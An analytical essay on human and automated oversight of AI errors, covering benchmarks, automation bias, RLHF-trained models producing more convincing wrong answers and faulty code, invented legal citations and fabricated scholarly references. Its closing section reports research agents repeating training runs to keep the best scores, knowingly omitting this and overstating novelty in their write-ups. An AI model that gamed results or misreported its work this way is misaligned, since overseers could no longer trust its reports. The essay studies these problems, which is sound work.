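SimpleQA leaves out disputed facts, and the FACTS memory test includes only questions whose answers Wikipedia confirms. The very high SimpleQA scores of models with search are therefore weak evidence of how accurate those models are on contested or barely documented facts.

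### How a link changes the cost of checking

A link saves the overseer the work of finding a source. To check a claim about the museum, they can open the page and look for the year. HalluHard also requires word-for-word quotations from the source, so the overseer can search the page for the quoted words.

Citations save less time when the evidence is deep in a long document. Fan and colleagues report that two postgraduate students took around ten hours to extract and check more than 120 claims from HalluHard's research questions. If each student spent ten hours, a claim took about five minutes even with its citation, because the students had to understand the papers before judging the claims.

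An overseer in a hurry might check only that the cited works exist and match their descriptions. In every hundred claims GPT-5.2 made on the research questions, this overseer would catch 28 bad ones when the model had no web search and 6 when it did. They would miss 47 without search and 46 with it, but would probably conclude from the drop in errors caught that search had nearly solved the problem. With Opus 4.5, the number missed would fall from 45 to 23, so search can reduce undetected errors even for careless checkers, but doesn't always.

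Links also make automatic checking more practical. HalluHard's automatic judge checked ten replies for about $0.11 in searches, plus the cost of running a model. Similar replies took the students hours. The judge agreed with the students' joint verdict on 97% of claims when checking whether a source existed, and on 88% when checking whether the source supported the claim. The students agreed with each other about equally often on the two questions. The judge was therefore less reliable at detecting claims that their sources don't support, which are also the errors that search is worst at removing.

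## Experiments on whether people catch the remaining errors

Benchmarks count a model's errors, but the harm depends on how many of them the overseer accepts. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) measured both in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, ranging from early models that only continue a text to versions of GPT-4 trained to follow instructions.

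The models added numbers of up to 100 digits, unscrambled anagrams, named the largest city within a given distance of another city, answered science questions and did small office tasks such as putting a list of drugs in order. Each question had a difficulty rating from 0 to 100, an estimate of the chance that an average person would fail it. Zhou and colleagues classified about 4.2 million answers as correct, incorrect or avoidant.

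The larger and more instructable models gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, because they avoided far fewer questions. GPT-4 avoided almost none. Part of this change is less worrying than it sounds, because early models often "avoided" a question by producing irrelevant text, and some of the new wrong answers replaced that text rather than an admission of ignorance.

There was almost no range of difficulty in which it was safe to rely on the models. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even on the easiest questions, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. If a new model mostly corrects errors on hard questions, a larger share of its remaining errors will be on easy ones. That is the opposite of the shift hypothesis, at least when difficulty means how hard people find a question to solve.

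In a separate survey, people recruited online judged whether models' answers were correct. They reliably caught errors in easy additions and in many anagrams, where checking is simple. On the other tasks, Zhou and colleagues found that people accepted wrong answers too often for safe use at nearly every level of difficulty. People recognised which questions were hard, but they didn't reject more of the answers to them, even though more of those answers were wrong.

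Most of the participants were not experts, and the models were already old when the paper came out. Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024) collected reactions to the paper. Pablo Haya noted that the journal had received the paper in June 2023, and he reported a significant improvement when he tried OpenAI's newer o1-preview on its examples. Andreas Kaltenbrunner doubted that many people use chatbots for anagrams and long additions.

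Zhou and colleagues responded with examples from four later models. o1-preview unscrambled "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". On some very hard problems, the o1 models spent more than a minute reasoning and then gave a wrong answer. These hand-picked examples show that such errors still occurred, but not how often. The AA-Omniscience scores are a better guide to whether the trend lasted, and they show that it continued from GPT-4o to o3 and then reversed.

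### Training on human approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training itself can make errors harder to notice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to imitate people's judgements, then train the language model to score highly on it. If people tend to approve a certain kind of wrong answer, the reward model may learn to give it high scores.

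In the reading task, a model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to judge the model's answer and could consult the story. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

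| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted, before training | After | Mistaken judgements of all answers, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model made for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The increase came from errors that had become more convincing. Evaluators didn't know which version of the model had written an answer, so greater trust in the trained model can't explain the increase. A change in how often the model erred can't explain it either, because the first two columns of figures cover only questions that both versions got wrong.

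Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, the arguments were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more persuasive. In programming, training rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. Its faulty programs could then pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while those it wrote before training typically failed the first. The trained model's faulty programs were also harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on those tests.

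Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later re-examined the setup in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found serious problems. The code cut the stories so short during training that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model was not given the story at all and could judge only whether an argument sounded good, so being right did little to increase the language model's reward.

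Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, using full stories, a newer language model and reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the story. They also criticised the programming experiment because its code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The limit may have encouraged dense code.

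They didn't repeat the human study, and its measurements still show that people accept more wrong answers when the arguments for them are better. But the experiment is poor evidence that ordinary training on human feedback has this effect. It fits the narrower claim that training favours persuasive errors when the grader can't detect them. Wen and colleagues' comparison supports this claim, since models trained on actual correctness misled people far less often.

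### Missed errors in newer models

Two studies from 2026 suggest that people still miss many of newer models' errors. Neither compares a model before and after training, so they can't show whether the errors have become more subtle.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes people overseeing an AI programmer whose code contained silent defects, such as faulty logic for calculating refunds. Participants resolved 27.8% of the defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second (probably 10 of 36 and 18 of 35, based on the percentages and the total of 71). Resolving a defect meant noticing it, getting it corrected and verifying the correction. Some participants saw evidence of a defect but didn't resolve it, so people noticed more defects than these figures show.

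In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to GPT-5-mini and to more than 420 people. The questions covered science, web research, long stories and the detection of deception. The model got 69% right, and the people's majority answer was right on 50%. The model was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9% of questions.

The model was wrong on about 31% of the questions, and people had the right answer to fewer than a third of those. An overseer who checks the model by working out the answer independently would therefore usually be wrong on those questions too. They might notice that the two answers differ, but would have no good reason to prefer their own.

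### When errors are rare

People also miss things simply because they are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target and varied how often it appeared. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

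If the same thing happened with false claims, better models would make their overseers worse at catching errors, even if the errors were no harder to spot. But the effect in Wolfe's experiment is too small to cancel the benefit of fewer errors. Among 1,000 images, people would miss 35 of 500 targets (7%) at the higher target rate and 3 of 10 (30%) at the lower one, so the number missed would fall by more than 90%.

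*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that the effect also occurs outside the laboratory, in radiologists, airport security officers and drivers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Rarity is probably not the only reason, since some tumours and weapons are hard to see.

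People may miss rare targets because they learn to expect nothing and answer "no" more readily. This would lead to fewer false alarms as well as more misses, and both occur in experiments. Their attention may also drift. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared 60 people's searches for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most of the misses to this drift.

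Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven ways to reduce the effect, including having two people search together and forcing slower responses. Only adding short bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback improved detection, but it also increased false alarms.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on a task closer to AI work, labelling images to train a model. Students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones, even though they knew the percentage. Taking the majority view of seven students raised the miss rate further.

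The arithmetic explains why. If each reviewer independently catches an error with probability c, a majority of three catches it with probability

c³ + 3c²(1 − c)

which is lower than c whenever c is below one half. For c = 0.4, the majority catches only 35%. A rule that investigates any claim that even one of the three flags would catch 78%, but it would also collect the false alarms of all three.

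In a second experiment, 290 people labelled cells on a commercial platform where a fifth of the cells were cancerous. Some images came with feedback, and when half of those images showed cancerous cells instead of a fifth, people missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also helped once Epping and colleagues had adjusted the group's probabilities, which tended to be too low. The group then missed about 9% of cancers, compared with 28% for yes-or-no votes with the same feedback, and its false alarm rate was about 3%.

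An organisation could use a similar method to check AI output by mixing claims it knows to be false into its reviewers' work and telling them afterwards which ones they missed. It is uncertain whether this would work as well for text, because a reader may have to consult a source to tell a false claim from a true one, while a cell is visible at a glance.

### When people trust the source

People who could find an error on their own may stop looking once a system has given an answer. This tendency to accept automated advice and disregard contrary evidence is called automation bias, and psychologists first described it in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites a study by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest experimental estimate of this bias.

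Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten were correct, to establish trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Right rating when the suggestion was correct | Right rating when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
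| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Errors were common in this experiment, so the low-prevalence effect can't explain much of the drop. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers had invented the suggestions, and a real system's errors might occur on images that are hard for everyone. The study measures how people respond to supposed AI advice and doesn't give an error rate for clinics.

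Other medical studies had similar results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study in which 223 healthcare professionals were less accurate when given wrong AI advice than with no AI advice. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians using a leading language model showed automation bias even when the model was wrong.

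People also defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. So if errors shifted towards claims that take an hour to check, overseers would find them harder to detect and would also be less inclined to look for them.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which errors on easy tasks lowered people's estimates of a system's accuracy more than errors on hard tasks did. A model that stops making errors on easy tasks may therefore gain more trust than its overall error rate justifies.

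In a survey of 1,503 Americans, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, found high awareness that chatbots make mistakes. Many respondents said they checked AI output, for example against other online sources, but the survey doesn't show how well they check. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiments accepted many wrong answers, even though checking was their job and they earned more for correct judgements.

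### Evidence, verdicts and critiques

Most proposals for helping people catch errors use another model. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested several such aids on 1,918 sentences from replies by Google's Gemini. Its AI fact-checker broke each sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted evidence and gave a verdict. It judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of human raters.

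The raters still did better than the fact-checker on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, judging 71.3% correctly compared with its 60.5%. Using the raters' judgements for those sentences and the fact-checker's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When the raters also saw the evidence the fact-checker had found, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%, with about 29% fewer mistakes than the fact-checker made alone.

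Raters who saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict as well as its evidence did no better overall than raters without help. On low-confidence sentences, raters who saw only the evidence (search results and quotations) did better than those without help where the fact-checker's verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse where it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% where the verdict was right, but made raters significantly worse where it was wrong.

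Showing evidence also stopped helping as raters gained practice. In a later round, unassisted raters' average accuracy across all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the display with the verdict, reasoning and confidence score now reduced overall accuracy. Jain and colleagues conclude that designers must keep adapting such aids to the skill of the people using them.

This division of labour depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong. In the study by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, GPT-5-mini was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, and sending its low-confidence questions to people raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. Showing people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, raised their accuracy on these questions from 28.4% to 38.3%. The improvement came mainly from people adopting correct suggestions. When the AI was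 wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

Written critiques have a similar weakness. CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to criticise code, outperformed individual people, but Jain and colleagues note that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers received AI-written code reviews. The reviews redirected the developers' attention and helped them find more minor problems, but did not help them find more of the serious ones or save time.

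Another approach is to make the original answer easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on school mathematics problems and rewarded solutions that a weaker model could verify. Training only for correct answers had made solutions harder for people to check in a short time. The extra reward made them easier to check but reduced accuracy somewhat. School mathematics problems have known answers, so the method may work less well for claims that nobody can grade.

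### False alarms from automatic checkers

A fully automatic checker saves the most human time, but someone still has to deal with its false alarms. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested one on published AI papers. Researchers confirmed 263 of its 316 flags (83%) as real mistakes. When they planted 90 mistakes, the checker found 60% of them. It did best on formulas (67%) and worse on ordinary text (56%) and cross-references (54%).

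The share of flags that are correct depends on how common errors are. Suppose a checker catches 60% of false claims and wrongly flags 2% of true ones. The table shows what it would flag in 1,000 claims.

| False claims | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 40 | 18 | 77% |
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 20 | 23% |

With the better model, fewer errors get through, but more than three-quarters of the flags are false. A person who investigates the flags may start to dismiss them, and the real errors would again be rare among the many items to review. As a model improves, its checker therefore needs a lower false-alarm rate for its flags to remain equally believable.

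### Whether checkers share a model's blind spots

Two imperfect checks work well together only if they miss different errors. Suppose a human reviewer misses 50% of errors and an AI checker misses 40%. If their misses are independent, 20% of errors get past both. If the reviewer misses every error the checker misses, 40% get past both and the reviewer adds nothing. The same reasoning applies when one model checks another.

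Some evidence suggests that different models' errors overlap. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found near-perfect accuracy overall, but on the hardest questions, models from different families gave identical wrong answers. Checking those answers with a second company's model would not have caught the errors. Because the questions were multiple-choice, some of the agreement could be chance. It could also come from overlapping training data, and the study can't determine which explanation applies.

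*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 100 errors planted in research papers. Only seven were missed by every system, though all the systems did poorly at noticing when a paper left out something it should contain. The planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. The test also didn't measure false alarms, so a system that flagged nearly everything could have scored well.

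A checker may also lack the information it needs. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes tests in which AI reviewers looked for planted bugs in short Python functions. Some of the bugs were errors only under the conventions of a particular industry. For example, one function marked an aircraft as due for maintenance only when it had reached its limits for both flight hours and flight cycles, although reaching either should have been enough. Detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model family and on how obscure the convention was. These rates are rough because each experiment used only five functions.

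Reading a model's internal activity might avoid the problem of persuasive wording, but results have been mixed. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier trained on this activity. It was almost perfect at identifying faulty programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but did little better than chance on their own model, which had learned to write convincing faulty programs from the reward alone.

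## Errors found in court filings, scholarly papers and agents' reports

Researchers who plant errors know how many there are to find. In everyday use nobody knows, and a record of mistakes can contain only those that someone caught. Such records also grow as more people use AI. The count is a product of four quantities:

recorded errors = pieces of AI-assisted work × share with an error × share of those that someone catches × share of catches that enter the record

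Recorded errors can rise even as AI tools become more reliable. Suppose lawyers file ten times as many AI-assisted briefs as before, the share that cite an invented case halves, and judges become twice as likely to catch one. Recorded errors would then rise tenfold. A falling count would be just as ambiguous, because it could mean that people had stopped noticing errors.

### Court decisions about invented law

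Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material made up by AI. It leaves out mere accusations, with a few exceptions, and includes warnings as well as penalties. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them written that year. The total had tripled to 2,184 by 10 October 2026, according to the legal data company Vaquill (2026). Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026). The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate British list, which reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations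 Tracker*, 2026).

Vaquill also counted the American entries that involve a lawyer and found 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to 12 October. At that pace, 2026 would end with about 460, a little more than double the 2025 figure. The rise from 2024 to 2025 was fifteenfold, so relative growth seems to be slowing, though late additions could change the figures for 2025 and 2026.

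It is hard to say how much of the growth comes from wider use of AI or better detection. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. That increase is much too small to explain a doubling, but the figures don't show how heavily the associates use AI, and most summer associates are law students, who don't usually sign court filings. Opponents and judges have also had three years to learn to look up suspicious citations since a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023 for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up.

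The database is also a poor guide to whether newer models make fewer errors, because courts seldom find out which model a lawyer used. Vaquill found a named tool in only 117 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers. About half of those mention ChatGPT or a GPT model, and 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers. Some errors reaching the courts come from models well behind the current ones. One decision from January 2026 concerns a report produced with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. In another January case, *Gharavi v. Google*, the nonexistent citation came from the research service Bloomberg Law. The judge accepted that the lawyer had relied on the service in good faith and imposed no sanction.

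### From invented cases to misdescribed ones

Charlotin sorts the errors into fabricated material, false quotations, misrepresented material and outdated advice. Hicks, who writes for the Free Law Project, a non-profit that publishes American court records, lists what it takes to catch several kinds of legal mistake. The table combines the two lists. Its last column shows how many of the 50 newest decisions in the database as of late January 2026 included each kind of error. One decision can include several kinds.

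| Error | What catches it | Decisions, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case or document | Looking up the citation | 47 |
| False quotation from a real source | Opening the source and searching for the words | 10 |
| Real case that a later court has overturned | A citator, a service that tracks what later courts did with a case | 2 |
| Real source that doesn't support the point | Reading the source carefully | 17 |
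| Needless concession or dropped argument | A lawyer who knows the client and the case | Not recorded |

The checking cost rises roughly from top to bottom. Looking up a citation takes no legal training, and the Free Law Project has made it almost free. Its software can compare every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in its records. A citator takes little time but usually requires a paid subscription. The project is building a free one, and it needed more than 80 volunteer legal experts to help create the test data. No tool yet replaces a careful reading of the case. (The errors in the last row are bad judgement and not confabulation, but they show how far the cost can rise.)

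Invented cases, the easiest errors to catch, appear in 94% of these decisions. Of the 17 decisions that mention a misdescribed source, 16 also mention an invented one. One explanation is that lawyers who don't check their citations make both mistakes. Another is that judges and opponents who find an invented case read the other citations more closely, and that misdescriptions mostly go unnoticed when every case in a brief exists. HalluHard gives some support to the second explanation, since GPT-5.2 with search misdescribed real papers far more often than it invented them. If lawyers' tools do the same, these decisions mention only a small part of the misdescribed cases.

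These counts cover about two weeks. There seems to be no reliable count of the categories by year, so the hypothesis that legal errors have shifted is untested here. For at least one of the 50 decisions, the court had not established whether the brief contained invented material, and the entry relies on Charlotin's own automatic checker, PelAIkan. Wider use of such checkers would add misdescribed cases to the record even if lawyers' errors stayed the same, so even a yearly count would need careful interpretation. If models stopped inventing cases but kept misdescribing real ones, the database would probably shrink, because no obvious error would prompt an investigation.

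### Corrections that leave the error in place

In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, the plaintiffs' lawyer replaced a faulty brief with one whose errors were harder to find (Brinsa, 2026, *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*). In January the defendants told the court that the first brief contained false quotations and false statements of law. The next day the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted to revising the brief with an AI tool and not checking the citations afterwards, and submitted a new version. It no longer had the quotation marks, but it still described the cases wrongly. Because the cases were real and there were no quoted words to search for, only someone who read the decisions could discover the mistake. The defendants had evidently read them, and they wrote to the court again.

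An Oregon court dealt with a similar repair in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. According to Vaquill, lawyers deleted the invented cases from a filing but left the statements of law that those cases supposedly supported. In December 2025, the court called this a coverup rather than a correction. Both repairs removed what was easiest to check and kept the claims that mattered to the argument.

Almost the reverse happened in a British case from October 2026, where the citation was false but the court upheld the legal principles it was meant to support. Rose (2026), in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, reports that a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) had cited a nonexistent 2024 decision, *R v J*, three times in a written record of why a prosecution should continue. The prosecutor said the citation was a mistake for *R v JTB*, a 2009 House of Lords decision,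 but the defence replied that the principles in the record were not in that case either. The court called the prosecutor's explanation unsatisfactory but decided that the error didn't affect the outcome, because the issue was whether the principles were correct and it rejected the defence's criticisms of them.

The judges didn't say how *R v J* got into the record, and it may not have come from an AI tool, since people also misremember case names. The example still shows that checking legal principles can be much harder than checking whether a case exists. Anyone with access to a legal database could establish that *R v J* doesn't exist, but it took a High Court hearing to settle whether the principles were sound.

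Errors that are easy to check can also survive for months if nobody checks them. In July 2026 the CPS admitted that AI had produced two nonexistent cases in its papers for an extradition appeal. Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* reports that the CPS first cited them in 2025 and that a junior barrister then carried them over into another document. Both citations were before the court when it considered whether to let the appeal proceed, and nobody noticed that the cases didn't exist. The junior barrister raised doubts internally only shortly before the opposing side did.

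### Invented references in published papers

Scholarly papers are easier to audit than court filings because a program can look up every title in a reference list. The audit can include papers in which nobody has found an error, so it gives an error rate rather than just a list of known cases.

The largest audit covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for each title in an index built from two scholarly databases and matched 95.1% of the references. They then used a language model to remove items that weren't academic works and to repair badly extracted titles, and searched Google Scholar for the 1.54% that remained unmatched. Some real references still had no match, for instance because no database covers them, so the researchers used the unmatched rate from before language models spread as a baseline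 and attributed only the excess to AI.

| Archive | Main fields | Excess unmatched references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computing | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Biomedical journals | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four archives gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025. Nearly two-thirds of the monthly total comes from PubMed Central, of which Zhao and colleagues examined a 10% sample.

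A second audit gives far lower figures. Topaz and colleagues checked about 97 million references in biomedical papers and found 4,046 fabricated ones, according to the summary of their *Lancet* study in Badalova and Mayr's *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026). The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference was 1 in 2,828 in 2023, 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in early 2026. Papers in Zhao and colleagues' biomedical sample have about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% would mean roughly one fabricated reference for every seven papers.

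Much of this gap probably comes from the methods. Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a DOI or a PubMed number, so they missed invented papers listed without one. They counted a reference as fabricated only if the number led to a different work and the title could not be found anywhere. Zhao and colleagues' method includes invented papers without a number, but it would also count titles that go unmatched for any other new reason as hallucinated. The rate of fabricated references is therefore uncertain by more than a factor of ten. Both audits show a steep rise, which in the *Lancet* figures was tenfold in about three years.

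These audits can't show whether models invented references more often as they improved over the same three years, because the audits measure invented references as a share of all references, not of those that a model suggested. Suppose authors once took 0.5% of their references from a chatbot that invented 40% of them, and now take 5% from one that invents 8%. Invented references would rise from 0.2% to 0.4% of the total, even though a suggested reference was one-fifth as likely to be invented. Zhao and colleagues found that the increase was steepest from mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and suggest that tools which search for sources and write citations automatically may have caused it.

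The audits also do not prove that AI produced any particular reference. The *Lancet* study lists paper mills, which sell fake research, and deliberate manipulation as other possible causes. The link with AI is statistical. On arXiv, subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more unmatched references (a correlation of 0.44), as did individual papers with more of these signs.

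Counts from single conferences are smaller, but the cases are more certain. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined every paper from three conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025 and found nearly 300 with at least one nonexistent reference. Half of those papers were from the most recent conference, EMNLP 2025. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 3 invented references in one conference's 2025 proceedings and 17 in its 2026 proceedings. The 17 came from only seven publications, so a few careless authors could have caused much of the increase.

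### Who misses them

Most of the affected papers in the large audit contain only a few invented references among many real ones. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. A reviewer who checks two or three references in such a paper will usually find that they exist.

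Researchers who cite invented works also tend to be less able to recognise them. On arXiv, the last authors on these papers had published 62% fewer earlier papers than last authors on comparable ones. Where Zhao and colleagues could link an invented work's supposed author to a real person, that person had on average 69% more publications than authors named in comparable real references. A newcomer who sees a well-known name and a plausible title has little reason to suspect the reference.

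Later stages of review remove few of these errors. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of the nonexistent references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, who don't systematically check reference lists. They also traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published journal versions, which still contained 85% of the invented references. It seems more likely that hardly anyone checked these references than that checkers missed them because they were rare, the effect found in the image-search experiments.

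### What reference checkers flag

Automatic checkers could make finding bad references less work. Badalova and Mayr tested five of them on 104 references from three documents. They had verified every reference by hand and found 33 with serious problems, such as a title that doesn't exist, the wrong authors or an identifier that leads nowhere. The last column of the table applies each tool's false-alarm rate to 1,000 references of which 4 are bad, which is close to the rate on arXiv.

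| Tool | Caught, of 33 | Missed | False alarms, of 71 | False alarms per 1,000 references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 1 | 36 | 505 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 2 | 34 | 477 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 4 | 28 | 393 |
| HalRef | 24 | 9 | 53 | 743 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 15 | 20 | 281 |

On the test documents, about half of RefChecker's flags were correct. At the rate of bad references found on arXiv, a list of about 1,000 references would contain 4 bad ones. RefChecker would catch nearly all of them but also flag about 500 good references, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. An editor would have to check half the list by hand, which is hardly better than having no tool.

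These rates may overstate the problem for other documents. One paper supplied 65 of the 104 references, and the tools raised many false alarms because they misread reference lists in PDF files or searched databases that didn't cover the work. An author who supplies a clean list should get fewer false alarms. But other checks can produce many too. *Testing Our Foundations* started with 464 suspicious references, and researchers checking by hand found that only 30 were invented.

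All these tools check whether a work exists and whether its details are right, but not whether it supports the sentence that cites it. The audits have the same limit, and Zhao and colleagues counted only nonexistent titles, so this research can't show whether authors have begun to cite more real papers for claims those papers don't contain. As with the courts, the recorded errors are the kind that is easiest to catch.

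### Agents' reports on their own work

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, such as running experiments or writing software, and then reports what it did. An overseer can't check such a report against published sources, so they have to repeat the work, read the agent's logs and code, or accept the report without checking it.

The research group Epoch AI ran into this problem when it tested whether agents could invent a new way to train models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each received 3,000 hours on specialised processors, equal to 125 days on a single one. Epoch compared their methods with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after adjusting for speed, and Fable 5's did not improve performance.

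Both write-ups made the results look better than they were. When the agents struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results. Scores vary by chance from run to run, so this makes a useless method look good. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the method's true average. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. A reader who saw only the final score couldn't have known how many attempts it took.

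This was mostly not confabulation in the sense of a model filling a gap in its knowledge. The transcripts show that both models knew the repeats would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its own as being "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The write-ups also presented the methods as new and barely acknowledged the earlier work that the models' reasoning showed they had drawn on. Owen and Bye point out that the problem with the write-ups was what they left out, not anything directly untrue. They consider it unclear how much of this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

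A different error from Epoch's tests looks more like an honest mistake. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models. It limited the length of their output so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Nothing in the published account suggests that Astra had identified the real cause.

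| Report | What had happened | What would reveal it | Likely kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol: the new method raises scores | They repeated runs and kept the best | The number of runs in the logs | Omission, apparently knowing |
| Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol: the method is new | They had built on existing methods | The agents' reasoning, or knowledge of the field | Omission, apparently knowing |
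| GPT-6 Astra: the tested models often fail | Astra had set the output limit too low | Looking at the unfinished answers | False explanation, with no sign of intent |

The distinction affects the remedy. Training a model to admit ignorance may help with the false explanation, if the model can detect that it is unsure of the cause. It wouldn't obviously help with the repeated runs, since the models already had the information they left out. The overseer's work is much the same in all three cases, because they can't tell from a report why it is misleading. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of an agent's research carefully, which removes much of the benefit of using one.

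Epoch's researchers could do that checking because they are experts and had planned the comparison in advance. The overseers in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) were even better placed. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors graded the results. These graders had already answered the question themselves, which few real overseers will have done. They rejected both papers the agents produced. The five recurring weaknesses included poor judgement about what is worth publishing and failure to abandon dead ends. False reporting isn't one of the five, so agents can do bad research without making false claims.

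Epoch also tests agents on its own everyday work, such as planning research and designing graphics. In October the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria for a human employee on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard. These scores measure the quality of the work, not the honesty of the agents' reports about it. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A person can judge a basic chart fairly quickly, so an occasional bad one does little harm.

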